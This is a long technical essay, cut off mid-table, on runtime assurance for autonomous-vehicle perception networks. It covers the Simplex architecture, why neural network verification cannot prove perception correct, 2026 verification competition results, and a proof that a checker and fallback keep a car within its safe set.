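# Runtime assurance in place of exhaustive verification for deep perception networks

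## Perception networks, proofs and runtime checkers

Runtime assurance is a way of keeping a machine safe while one of its parts remains unproved. Engineers use the unproved part most of the time and add two simpler parts, a checker and a fallback. The checker, which many authors call a monitor, continuously checks whether the unproved part's output is safe to use. If it isn't, the fallback takes over with a simple, trusted action such as braking to a stop. The method developed in control engineering, where the unproved part was usually a complicated controller. More recently, researchers have tried to extend it to perception networks, the deep neural networks that turn camera or laser data into information about a vehicle's surroundings.

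### A truck missing from the list

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) towards a truck that has stopped in its lane 100 metres ahead. The car's perception network turns the camera image into a list of nearby objects and their distances, but leaves out the truck. The software that steers and brakes works from this list, so the car keeps its speed.

Failures of this sort occur on public roads. In March 2026 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), described crashes in which Tesla's driver-assistance system FSD "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path". Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, examined four fatal collisions that had public investigation reports. In three of them the system had not detected a truck, a semi-trailer or a crash barrier in the vehicle's path. In the fourth, the software repeatedly reclassified a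 pedestrian and ended up ignoring the person. Bansal and colleagues caution that these failures did not necessarily cause the collisions. In September 2026 NHTSA began investigating openpilot, driver-assistance software from comma.ai. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, reported that all five crashes were into stopped vehicles, but the crash count does not show whether the software failed to detect those vehicles or detected them and failed to brake.

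To a computer, a camera image is a grid of numbers, typically three for every pixel. A scan from a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, is a cloud of points in space. The network passes these numbers through many layers of arithmetic and produces output that a driving program can use. Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021), in *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception*, list the common tasks as classifying an image, detecting objects in it, estimating depth, and assigning each pixel to a category such as road.

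The network learns to do this from a large set of labelled examples that developers collect, rather than from hand-written rules. An automatic procedure adjusts the network's internal weights until its outputs match the labels. The developers then measure accuracy on further examples from the same collection. A car will eventually meet scenes unlike any in that collection, and Rahman and colleagues report that accuracy drops on such scenes. The network often assigns high confidence to its wrong answers, so its confidence score is a poor warning of errors.

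### What proof, testing and checking can each establish

A proof needs a specification, a precise statement of which outputs are correct for which inputs. The specification of a vending machine might be that it releases one can for each payment of the right amount and none otherwise. Engineers can then try to prove that the machine's program obeys the specification for every possible input, including inputs nobody thought to try. Such proofs take a lot of work. Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Control*, give the example of seL4, a small operating-system kernel whose roughly 10,000 lines of code needed some 200,000 lines of hand-written proof and 25 to 30 person-years of work.

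The lack of a specification is a worse obstacle to verifying a perception network than the expense. No one knows how to say, in terms of pixel values, which images contain a truck. Jackson and colleagues point out that developers turn to machine learning precisely because they have no succinct statement of this kind. Proof tools also struggle with networks as large as driving requires.

Testing before deployment requires a sample and a way to recognise failure, rather than such a statement for every conceivable image. It yields a statistical claim, but a strong claim takes a lot of testing. Jackson and colleagues cite a figure of 275 million miles without a death for 95% confidence that driverless cars kill fewer people per mile than human drivers, who cause roughly one death per 100 million miles. If deaths occur at random at a rate of λ per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is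 e^(−λn), which falls to 5% once n reaches about three times the average distance between deaths.

A large robotaxi fleet can now cover such a distance. But an objection that Jackson and colleagues raise in a footnote still holds, that the statistics describe only the software that drove the miles and no longer apply once developers change the code. Aviation sets a harder target. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) cites a threshold of one in a billion flight hours for the most serious failures. By the same arithmetic, a test would need three billion hours without a failure, or a thousand aircraft flying day and night for more than 300 years.

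Runtime checking establishes something narrower than a proof about the network. A pharmacist who checks each prescription for a dangerous dose learns little about the doctor's general competence, but can stop a dangerous prescription. Similarly, a runtime checker assesses only the current proposed action, so images that never arrive do not matter. The checker must work fast enough to leave time for a different action, and a safe alternative must exist. Engineers can still use proof for the more modest task of verifying the checker.

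### The terms of a safety argument

The safe set contains all the states of a system in which no harm is occurring. For a car and a wall, it contains every combination of position and speed in which the two are not touching. Hobbs and colleagues show why this is too generous to steer by: a car two feet from the wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet. What a checker must protect is a smaller set, the recoverable set, which contains the states from which the fallback can always keep the system inside the safe set. (Hobbs and colleagues use other names. Their "constraint set" is the safe set as defined here, and their "safe set" is closer to the recoverable one.)

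Suppose the car approaching the truck is travelling at 30 metres per second and can brake at 6 metres per second squared. It needs 30² / (2 × 6) = 75 metres to stop, so at 100 metres from the truck it can still recover. At its current speed, it covers the next 25 metres in less than a second. After that, the car is still in the safe set, but braking can no longer prevent the collision.

The trusted base consists of the parts of a system that must work for the safety claim to hold, even if everything else fails. For example, someone who opens an encrypted connection to a bank over a café's wireless network relies on the phone and the bank's server to encrypt and decrypt correctly. The messages stay secret even if the café's router is faulty or hostile. Proof takes so much work per line of code that a small trusted base is often the only kind that can be proved in practice. Designers also have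 to show that the parts outside the base cannot interfere with those inside.

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is acceptably safe in its operating conditions. People trust a new skyscraper on this basis. Engineers can't test it by trying to knock it down, so they argue from the loads, materials and calculations. For a car, the argument covers software, sensors, brakes and the road surface. Engineers can prove some steps mathematically, while others, such as how well tyres grip wet asphalt, rest on measurement and expert judgment.

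Operating conditions, called the "operational design domain" in industry standards, are the weather, places, speeds and objects for which the designers built the system. The safety case does not apply outside these conditions, so the car needs some way to detect that it has left them. This detection can also fail. In the Tesla crashes that NHTSA reviewed, which involved conditions such as glare and airborne obscurants, FSD did not detect that its cameras were impaired, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash.

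A checker can make two kinds of error. A missed hazard is a dangerous situation in which it does not intervene, and a false alarm is an intervention when the proposed action was safe. Either error is easy to eliminate if the other is ignored. Jackson and colleagues observe that a checker will miss no hazards if it never lets the car move, and will raise no false alarms if it never intervenes.

False alarms are dangerous on a road because emergency braking on a clear motorway endangers whoever is behind. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, reported two deadly US collisions in which Teslas were standing still in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons the cars had stopped, so it is not publicly known whether false alarms were responsible. The collisions do show that a stationary car is not always safe, which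 complicates the choice of a fallback.

### Simplex and the Boeing 777

The best-known statement of the idea is a 2001 article by the computer scientist Lui Sha, "Using simplicity to control complexity". His Simplex design runs a complex high-performance controller beside a simple high-assurance one, with decision logic that switches between them. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates the architecture to twenty years earlier, a few years before Sha's article.

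Sha's case for a simple backup is partly arithmetic. The University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of course slides based on his own, starts from the observations that complexity breeds bugs, that the last few bugs are the hardest to find, and that every budget is finite. The slides express these in one formula for the probability R that a program runs without failure for a time t:

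R = e^(−kCt/E)

Here C is the program's complexity, E is the effort put into it and k is a constant. If a program given all the available effort fails once in ten years on average, its chance of getting through the first year without failing is e^(−0.1), or about 90%. A traditional way to improve reliability is to have separate teams write three versions and let the majority decide. But each version then gets a third of the effort, so its chance of getting through the year falls to e^(−0.3), or 74%, and the chance that at least two of the three do so is 83%. If the effort is instead split equally between the original program and a backup with a tenth of its complexity, their chances are 82% and 98%, and the chance that at least one gets through the year is 99.6%.

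The calculation makes the design look somewhat better than it is, because it assumes that the two programs fail independently and that the switch between them never fails. Even so, the gap is wide enough to explain the idea's appeal.

Power steering, another example in the slides, has the same structure. The motor makes steering easy, and a mechanical linkage keeps the car steerable if the power fails. The Boeing 777 applied the principle to flight control. According to Jackson and colleagues, the aircraft has a complex controller that performs very well over a wide range of conditions, and a secondary controller, based on the control laws of the older 747, that keeps the aircraft within the limits of that earlier, simpler design.

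In the laboratory, Simplex kept a rod balanced upright on a moving cart. Developers could upload untested control programs while the rod was balancing, according to *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008), a doctoral thesis that Sha supervised. If a new program let the rod drift too far, the simple controller took over before the rod fell.

The unproved component can also be a person. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who lost consciousness in an F-16 over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic ground collision avoidance system then rolled the wings level and pulled up with less than 3,000 feet to spare. The Air Force had begun installing the system less than two years before.

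### The substitution argument

Applied to a perception network, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. Nobody can prove the network correct over all the inputs it may meet.
2. Engineers can prove a checker and a fallback correct, because both are small and both have a specification. The checker must refuse any action that would take the car out of the recoverable set. The fallback, starting anywhere in that set, must keep the car safe.
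3. Suppose these two parts suffice for safety, so that they keep the car in the safe set whatever the network puts out.
4. Then the network lies outside the trusted base, and its errors no longer matter to the proof.

If the argument succeeds, it also removes the concern in the footnote about changing code. Hobbs and colleagues note that engineers need not repeat the safety proof when they change the unproved component, and that the proof gets no harder as that component grows more complex. A manufacturer could therefore retrain its network every week. They add that runtime assurance does not replace the need for some confidence in the unproved component. One reason is that a car with a bad network would spend much of its time in the fallback.

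The argument depends almost entirely on step 3, and perception poses an immediate problem for that step. A checker that compares the car's stopping distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle needs a source for the second distance. If that source is the network's list of detected objects and the network has missed a truck, the checker correctly computes from the list that the road is free, and approves. The car then hits the truck, even though the checker's proof still holds.

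The older systems mostly avoided this problem. Two simple sensors measure the angle of a rod and the position of its cart, and the ground beneath an F-16 does not move and can be mapped in advance. Even so, Crenshaw remarks that Simplex could not have kept the rod up if a sensor had been faulty. Jackson and colleagues argue that in a car, interpreting the sensor data is more complicated and error-prone than controlling the vehicle. The standard design leaves that interpretation outside the safety controller, but the main and safety controllers both depend on it. The trusted base therefore still includes the network that engineers wanted to exclude.

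Jackson and colleagues decided against giving the checker some perception of its own. They argue that a checker should be simple enough to verify, raise few false alarms and miss few hazards, and that a checker that does its own perception can meet any two of these requirements but not all three. Even telling a snowflake from a real obstacle takes an algorithm that is hard to verify.

Bansal and colleagues, including Sha, are more hopeful because they think avoiding a collision requires much less perception than driving does. A checker has to detect that something is ahead and determine how far away it is, but it doesn't have to identify it as a truck, a trailer or a crash barrier.

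## Why a perception network cannot be proved correct over all its inputs

The substitution argument assumes that nobody can prove a perception network correct over all the inputs it may receive. If engineers could do so, they could leave out the checker. This assumption is worth examining because neural network verification tools have improved quickly, and the best can now prove some properties of a network with 138 million weights.

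Nobody can specify what a full proof should establish, the number of possible images is vast, and the verification problem is computationally hard in the worst case. Better tools help with the number of images and, in practice, with the computational hardness, but they cannot provide the missing specification.

### No specification to prove

A verifier is a program that tries to settle whether a neural network has a precisely stated property for every input in a given set. An engineer writes the property as constraints on the network's inputs and outputs. Verification works well for ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network takes five numbers that describe the state of the aircraft, so engineers could write ten properties in terms of those numbers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*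 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 resulting queries, with a limit of about two minutes for each.

Suppose an engineer wants to write the same kind of property for a network that detects pedestrians. The inputs are pixel values, so the constraint must hold for every array of pixels that shows a pedestrian and for no other. But a pedestrian can be near or far, in a dark coat at night, or visible only as a pair of legs below the open door of a van, so almost any single pixel can have almost any value. Training doesn't supply the constraint either, because it produces millions of weights that describe what the network does rather than what it should do.

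A person can label any particular image, but a list of labeled images does not define the correct label for an image outside the list. People also disagree about how to label a life-size poster at a bus stop or a reflection in a shop window.

The problem is worse for distance, because a truck far away and a scale model close up can produce the same pixels in a single camera. No function from pixels to distances can be right in both cases. A network can still do well on the road, where trucks are much more common than scale models, but a proof over all images cannot rely on how often each occurs.

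Proving that a perception network always agrees with a second, better network used as its specification would not prove it correct, because both networks could miss the same truck.

A faster verifier doesn't help with any of this, because it only reduces the time needed to check a property that someone has already written down. For images, engineers can write down a substitute called local robustness, which requires the network to keep giving a stored photograph the label a person gave it when every pixel changes by at most a small amount, usually called ε. Most of the image benchmarks in VNN-COMP, the competition that Ladner and colleagues organise, use properties of this kind.

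Verification tools are no longer scarce. A team wrote Vibecheck, the 2026 runner-up, in two months with an AI coding agent, and it scored 2,279 points against the winner's 2,344. But even a verifier that answered every query in a second would not let the engineer prove the pedestrian detector correct over all its inputs.

### Counting images and counting linear pieces

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image networks, consists of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. If each is an ordinary 8-bit value from 0 to 255, there are 256^150,528 possible images. That is about 10^362,507, compared with about 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

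A verifier doesn't need to try the images one by one, so their number is less of an obstacle than it looks. For example, we can tell that 2x + 1 stays between 1 and 3 when x is between 0 and 1 without trying every value of x. A neural network is a more complicated formula, but a common type is made of similar pieces.

Each artificial neuron in a ReLU network computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, then outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The neuron is therefore a linear formula while that result stays positive and a constant zero while it stays negative. In any region of inputs where no neuron switches between the two, the whole network is one linear formula, and finding its largest value there is routine. Given enough time, a verifier could check the regions one at a time, and its results would cover every image in them.

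The question is how many regions there are. With two inputs and one layer of neurons, each neuron switches along a straight line in the plane. Three lines cut the plane into at most seven regions, and a hundred lines cut it into at most 5,051. With d inputs, n neurons cut the space into on the order of n^d regions, and every further layer can cut each of those regions again. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, give the resulting limit for a network of ℓ layers, the last of which only adds up its inputs, with up to n neurons in each of the others. The number of linear regions is at most on the order of

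n^((ℓ−1)d)

The limit on the number of linear pieces grows exponentially with the number of inputs. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons, which gives a limit of 50^30, or about 10^51. For an image network, the same formula gives a far larger number, and a cruder count gives a tighter limit. Each neuron is either on or off, so N neurons allow at most 2^N combinations. VGG-16, an older image classifier often used to test verification methods, has about 13.5 million ReLU neurons, so the limit is roughly 10^4,000,000. This is far more than the number of possible images, so in the worst case checking every piece would be no easier than checking every image.

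These are upper limits, and a trained network may have many fewer regions. Nobody could list even 10^51 regions, but the tools settled the ACAS Xu queries in two minutes because they didn't have to list most of them.

### Bounds and branches in a network with two neurons

The leading verifiers combine two techniques, bound propagation and branch-and-bound. A network with one input x and two neurons is enough to show both:

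h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, 2x − 1)

y = h₁ − h₂

Suppose x is a change in the brightness of one pixel, from −1 to 1, in a photograph of a truck. The output y is the score for "road clear", and the engineer wants to prove that it stays below 0.6 for every x in this range. Testing x at −1, 0 and 1 gives y = 0 each time but misses the peak of 0.5 at x = 0.5. The property is true, but the engineer has to prove it without knowing where the peak is.

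The simplest form of bound propagation passes a range of values through the network. Since x is at most 1, h₁ and h₂ both lie between 0 and 1, so y is at most 1 − 0 = 1. This bound is correct but too loose to show whether y can exceed 0.6. It combines h₁ = 1, which requires x = 1, with h₂ = 0, which requires x to be at most 0.5, and no single x meets both conditions.

A better method remembers how each neuron depends on x. The graph of h₁ is flat and then rises, and a straight line joining its two ends lies above it everywhere, so h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2. The graph of h₂ never falls below a(2x − 1), for any a between 0 and 1. Putting these together gives

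y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − a(2x − 1)

At a = 1/4 the terms in x cancel, and the bound is 0.75 for every x. No other value of a gives a better bound. The winner of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, optimises quantities like a automatically in networks with many layers.

The bound of 0.75 is still above 0.6, so the verifier splits the range at x = 0, where h₁ switches. This is the "branch" step in branch-and-bound. For x ≤ 0, both neurons output zero, so y = 0. For x ≥ 0, h₁ is exactly x, and the bound becomes y ≤ x − a(2x − 1). With a = 1/2, this is 0.5. Since y is below 0.6 on both halves, the proof is complete for every value of x.

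If the engineer had asked for y to stay below 0.4, no amount of splitting would have produced a proof, because the property is false. The verifier should instead return a counterexample, such as x = 0.5. Many tools search for a counterexample first, since a quick search often finds one.

Each split can double the number of cases, so 50 splits can mean 2^50, or about a million billion. But the verifier only has to split on neurons that can switch within the given range. If x could only range from 0.6 to 0.7, both neurons would stay on, y would be exactly 1 − x, and no split would be needed. A small ε therefore gives tighter bounds and leaves fewer neurons undecided, which is the main reason why proofs about large image networks concern very small changes to an image.

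### Hardness in the worst case

Complexity theory gives good reason to think that no method can avoid the doubling for every network.

The verifier has to determine whether any allowed input makes the network produce a forbidden output. Checking a proposed input is easy, because it only requires running the network. Problems whose solutions are easy to check belong to the class NP, and the hardest of them are called NP-complete. Katz and colleagues argued in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange later repaired flaws in the proof and showed that the problem is hard even for networks with a single hidden layer.

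The standard way to prove such a result is to show that networks can encode a problem already known to be hard. One such problem is 3-SAT, where the task is to set variables to true or false so that every clause in a list holds. A clause is something like "p or not q or r". One benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe turns random 3-SAT problems into networks. A problem with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with v inputs, c + 2v neurons and two outputs.

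A network of this size can represent true as 1 and false as 0, with one neuron for each clause. For the clause "p or not q or r", the neuron max(0, q − p − r) outputs 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. The first output is 1 minus the sum of these neurons, so it reaches 1 only when no clause fails. The inputs could also be fractions, which represent neither true nor false. To rule these out, the network computes max(0, p) − max(0, 2p − 1) for each variable p. This is the two-neuron network from the example above, and between 0 and 1 its output is zero only at the two ends. The second output is the sum of these values, and the property requires it to be zero. An input that meets both conditions exists exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution.

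A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore be used to solve 3-SAT quickly, and so every problem in NP. Few computer scientists believe such a verifier exists, although nobody has proved that it doesn't.

NP-hardness is a claim about the worst case. Four tools in the 2026 competition correctly settled all 100 of these encoded problems, which had up to 100 variables, with a limit of about 100 seconds per problem. Engineers only need a verifier that works on their own networks, so NP-hardness alone doesn't rule out a proof about a particular perception network.

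Froese and colleagues asked whether verification gets easier when the network has few inputs. They compare it with finding a clique, a group of k people at a party who all know one another. Trying every group of ten among 1,000 guests takes on the order of 1,000^10 = 10^30 steps. An algorithm that took 2^k × n steps for n guests would need about a million. A problem is called fixed-parameter tractable if it has an algorithm of this second kind, whose running time may grow very quickly with k but does not have k in the exponent of n. Finding a clique is probably not fixed-parameter tractable, because it is hard for W[1], the lowest level of a hierarchy of problems that researchers believe to lie outside the tractable ones.

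Froese and colleagues translated a version of the problem of finding a clique of size k into a network with one hidden layer, whose number of inputs grows only in proportion to k. Deciding whether such a network ever produces a positive output is therefore W[1]-hard, with the number of inputs as the parameter. For a network of ℓ layers, the problem is W[ℓ − 1]-hard. Making the problem easy requires both few layers and few inputs. If the number of layers can grow, it is NP-hard even for a network with a single input.

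### What the refuted hypothesis changes

In the same paper, dated 3 September 2026, Froese and colleagues give a more exact result. Going through the linear regions takes about n^((ℓ−1)d) steps, and they showed that this simple method is essentially optimal if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. Under this hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT with v variables needs at least 2^(cv) steps in the worst case, for some constant c > 0.

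It is false. In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm that breaks the limit, along with a computer-checked proof. A second refutation appeared in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and by late November there was a simpler one, as Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives OpenAI's running time in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog he writes with Bill Gasarch. Apart from factors that matter little here, it is

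2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

Verification is still NP-hard. The proof translates 3-SAT into networks, and the new algorithm is far too slow to solve 3-SAT in polynomial time. The W-hardness results also still hold, because they too are translations from one problem to another. However, the Exponential Time Hypothesis no longer supports the claim that clique is not fixed-parameter tractable, so researchers who still believe this need other grounds.

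The claim that going through the regions is essentially optimal has lost its support, but it could still be true. Fortnow makes the same point about the many other results that relied on the hypothesis, and the refutation doesn't provide a faster verifier. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Gasarch suggests replacing the hypothesis with a weaker one, that for some c between 0 and 1 no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^c) steps. A lower bound for verification based on this would need a new derivation and would probably be weaker.

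The new algorithms make no difference at the scale of a real network. The improvement lies in the factor log log n / √log n, which shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and the hidden constant set to 1, it is still 0.97 for a million variables. The actual algorithm helps even less. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates from its parameters that it only does exhaustive search unless the input has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, whereas VGG-16 has fewer than 2^28 weights.

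Fortnow notes that the algorithm gives nothing new for problems such as the travelling salesman, because rewriting them as 3-SAT adds too many variables. The same would very likely happen with a network that does arithmetic on thousands of pixel values.

### Results on image networks in 2026

Competition results show the practical limits more clearly than complexity theory does. VNN-COMP, a competition for neural network verification tools, has run every year since 2020. Seven tools took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and thirteen took part in 2026. The organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost and count a query as solved if the tool either proves the property or finds a valid counterexample.

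The table gives the results Ladner and colleagues report for five image benchmarks. Where only a total time is available, the limit shown is an average.

| Network | Input values | Allowed change per value | Time per query | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 150,528 | Size not stated; from one pixel to all of them | 20 minutes | 18 of 18 proved |
| Residual network on TinyImageNet | 9,408 | Not stated | 100 seconds | 139 proved and 39 disproved, of 200 |
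| Two small vision transformers | 3,072 | 1/255 | 100 seconds | 200 of 200 proved, next best 123 |
| Reduced YOLO object detector | 8,112 | Not stated | 5 minutes | 66 of 72 proved |
| Three traffic-sign classifiers | 2,700 to 12,288 | 1 to 15, apparently on a scale of 255 | 8 minutes | 0 proved and 36 disproved, of 45 |

The VGG-16 result is impressive for a network of 138 million weights, but the perfect score doesn't show how much variation the network can tolerate unless the size of the change is also given. The queries range from changing one pixel to changing all of them, and one-pixel queries are much easier.

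The perfect score on the vision transformers is doubtful for a different reason. A tool called ACT proved all 200 properties, while the overall winner proved 123. The benchmark's designers had removed the queries for which they could find a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose a tool that wrongly reports a proof. In other benchmarks, the organisers marked ten of ACT's answers as incorrect or lacking a counterexample. This does not show that ACT's 200 proofs are wrong, but the winner's 123, or 61.5%, is the safer figure. These transformers are also tiny, with about 70,000 weights each, and they classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

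The traffic-sign networks come closest to a real driving task. They use weights restricted to two values so that they can run on cheap hardware, and the best recognises 96% of German test signs. No tool proved any of the 45 properties. The winning tool found counterexamples for 36, so in most cases a small change to the pixels does alter the network's answer, and a faster verifier would not have produced a proof.

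Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. One network in the competition correctly classifies 84% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, and α,β-CROWN could certify 66% as both correct and robust to changes of 2/255. When the developers trained the same design for changes of 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range, the figures fell to 57% and 35%. Ordinary networks exceed 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but without such a guarantee.

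The verifier can also be wrong. Eight of the thirteen tools, including the winner, returned at least one result that the organisers marked as incorrect or lacking a counterexample; the winner had one. Some errors come from rounding, because the proofs assume exact numbers while computers store them with limited precision. A safety case built on a proof would have to either assume the verifier is correct or use a separate program to check its proofs. Ladner and colleagues name such proof checking as a long-term goal for the competition.

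### One photograph and a small box around it

In the transformer benchmark, the proof from a solved query covers only one stored picture and every picture that differs from it by at most 1/255 in each value. On 8-bit images, this means that each of the 3,072 values can go up by one step, go down by one step or stay the same. That allows about 3^3,072, or 10^1,466, pictures. Proving a result for all of them is a real achievement, because no amount of testing could cover them.

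But there are about 10^7,398 possible pictures of that size, so covering them all would take about 10^5,932 such boxes. Most of those pictures are noise that no camera will ever record, so a fairer test is whether the box around one street photograph contains the next one. It almost certainly doesn't, because by the time a moving car's camera takes its next picture, edges have shifted by whole pixels and many values have changed by far more than one step. The proof for the first photograph therefore doesn't cover the second.

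The MetaRoom benchmark shows how small the boxes are in physical terms. Its boxes are computed from how far each pixel could change when a camera in a room moves on the order of 10 micrometres forwards or backwards, or rotates by 0.00025 degrees. A car at 30 metres per second covers 10 micrometres in a third of a microsecond. The best tools settled 99 of the 100 queries, and 93 of the answers were proofs.

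A local guarantee also depends on a person having labelled the stored photograph, so it can't show that the network is correct on a photograph nobody has labelled. If the network misses a truck in a new scene, it may also miss the truck in every picture in the box around that scene, in which case it would be robust there but still wrong.

A global guarantee would cover every input the system can receive. Verifiers can provide one when the inputs are few and have a physical meaning. The cersyve benchmark, for instance, tests whether a safety condition holds everywhere in the bounded state space of a control system, with two to six inputs. Three tools settled all 12 queries, proving six and disproving six. Verifying a checker that works from a position and a speed is a problem of this size.

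Other researchers have sought a global guarantee about robustness itself. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) builds on networks that Leino and colleagues trained for this purpose. The method computes a limit on how fast the network's scores can change as its input changes. If "truck" leads "road clear" by a wide enough margin, no input change smaller than ε can close the gap. Computing the limit takes some work but only has to be done once. A small program can then certify each output as it arrives. The developers proved this program's code correct, including its handling of rounding.

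This would remove the objection that the next photograph lies outside the box, because the certifier can draw a new box around every photograph. It works for fully connected networks on fairly small images. It certifies only that the answer is stable, so a network that confidently classifies a road with a truck on it as empty could receive a certificate.

### Object detectors

Most of these results concern classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture. A car needs a detector, which draws a box around each object it finds. *LipSSD* (2026) explains that detectors are harder to certify because their output contains a varying number of boxes, each with scores and coordinates, and because further steps discard low-confidence boxes and merge overlapping ones. The paper describes formal verification of detectors as limited in scope and not yet applicable to large models and datasets.

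Researchers have made some progress in verifying object detectors. *LipSSD* cites work by Cohen and colleagues that verifies a single-object detector by bounding the worst-case overlap between the predicted box and the true one. It also describes median smoothing, which works with larger detectors because it treats them as black boxes. The method runs the detector on many noisy copies of an image and takes the median of the results. It can guarantee that small changes, measured over the whole image, won't move the median beyond certain limits. The guarantee applies to the smoothed detector, and running a detector many times per image is a heavy computational load in a moving car.

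In VNN-COMP's YOLO benchmark, which is based on a popular family of object detectors, α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the 72 properties. To make this possible, the benchmark's designers replaced most of the network with a much smaller one and shrank the image to 52 by 52 pixels. The network still proposes 845 boxes per image. A property counts as proved if at least one of these boxes keeps the right object above a confidence threshold under every allowed small change to the image. The property covers the network's raw output, before the steps that discard and merge boxes, and it does not rule out phantom objects, which could make a car brake on a clear road.

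### Verifying scenes instead of pixels

The best reply from verification researchers is that correctness should be specified in terms of the scene rather than its pixels. A street scene has far fewer degrees of freedom than its image. If a program can generate the image from a few meaningful numbers, such as the distance to the car in front, the correct answer is known because it was one of the program's inputs.

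Cai, Arjomandbigdeli and Bak built a VNN-COMP benchmark on this principle. They trained a generator that takes the distance to a vehicle ahead and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces a camera image of 32 by 32 or 64 by 64 pixels. A second network predicts the distance from the image. Joined, the two form a single network with five inputs, and the property to verify is that the predicted distance stays close to the distance given to the generator. Unlike local robustness, this property concerns whether the perception is correct. It also covers images that differ in most of their pixels, as long as the generator can produce them.

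Reducing the inputs from thousands to five also makes the search much easier, even though some of the networks have tens of millions of weights. The two best tools settled 20 of the 21 queries, each covering a small range of the five inputs. Other researchers have applied the same approach to an aircraft that taxies by camera.

This reply deals with much of the difficulty about specifications, but it assumes that the generator, given the right numbers, can produce every image the real camera will record. The generator is itself a deep network that learned from examples, and nobody has a specification for it either. If it cannot produce an image of an overturned truck at dusk, the proof doesn't cover that scene. Engineers can test the generator by comparing its images with real ones, but testing a sample can't prove that it covers every image the camera will record.

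Of the 20 queries that the tools settled, 12 ended in a counterexample, meaning an input in the allowed range for which the predicted distance was wrong by more than the property permits. The verifier's result does not show whether the error came from the network that estimates the distance or the network that generates the image of the car.

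## How a checker and a fallback keep a system safe

Since nobody can prove the perception network correct, the safety argument must rest on the checker and the fallback. The central theorem about them has a short proof, but meeting its conditions on a real vehicle is harder.

### The theorem and its proof

Let S be the safe set and R the recoverable set, the part of S from which the fallback can always prevent harm. For a car behind a stopped truck, a state consists of the distance to the truck and the car's speed.

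Suppose the checker makes a decision at regular intervals, such as every tenth of a second. Each time, it either passes the command that the driving software proposes, which then acts until the next decision, or hands over to the fallback until then. The theorem has three conditions:

1. The system starts in R.
2. From every state in R, the fallback keeps the system in S for ever.
3. The checker passes a command only if every state that the system could reach before the next decision lies in R.

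If all three hold, the system never leaves S.

The proof is by induction on the decisions. Suppose the system is in R at one decision. If the checker passes the command, condition 3 ensures that the system stays in R until the next decision. If the checker rejects the command, the fallback acts, and every state the system passes through is also in R, because the fallback could continue from that state and keep the system in S forever. Either way, the system is still in R at the next decision. Since the system starts in R, it always stays in R, and therefore in S, which contains R.

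The perception network and the driving software appear nowhere in this proof. It holds equally well if the proposed commands are excellent or random.

Hobbs and colleagues describe two ways to check whether a state is in R. For a simple system, engineers can work out a formula in advance. For a complicated one, the checker can simulate the fallback from that state and see whether it reaches a state known to be safe, such as standing still, without leaving S. The F-16's ground collision avoidance system does this by comparing the predicted path of its pull-up manoeuvre with a terrain map. Simulation adapts easily to new surroundings but becomes less accurate the further ahead it predicts.

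### Deriving the stopping distance

A car that approaches a stationary obstacle at speed v and brakes with constant deceleration a takes v/a seconds to stop. Its average speed while braking is v/2, so it travels v²/(2a). A state is therefore in R if the distance to the obstacle is at least v²/(2a).

The checker needs a little more distance than this, because a command it passes will act until the next decision. If the time between decisions is L and the car holds its speed, it covers vL before the checker can intervene. The checker should therefore pass the command only if the distance is at least

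D = vL + v²/(2a)

At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with braking at 7.5 metres per second squared and a delay of 0.1 seconds, the stopping distance D is 2 + 26.7 = 28.7 metres. Suppose the car is approaching a stopped truck and the checker decides every 2 metres. At 30 metres it must refuse the command, because by the next decision, at 28 metres, the car could no longer stop in time. If the car starts its stop at 30 metres, it ends 1.3 metres short of the truck.

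Now suppose the distance reading is one metre too long. At a true distance of 28 metres the checker reads 29 and passes the command. At the next decision the car is 26 metres away and needs 26.7 to stop, so it hits the truck, though only at about 3 metres per second. The checker has to allow for the largest possible error in the reading, and for anything the driving software might do in the meantime, such as accelerate. If the car can accelerate at rate A and the reading can be too long by e, the required distance becomes

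D = vL + AL²/2 + (v + AL)²/(2a) + e

The table adds one allowance at a time for the car at 20 metres per second.

| Allowance added | Distance required |
|---|---|
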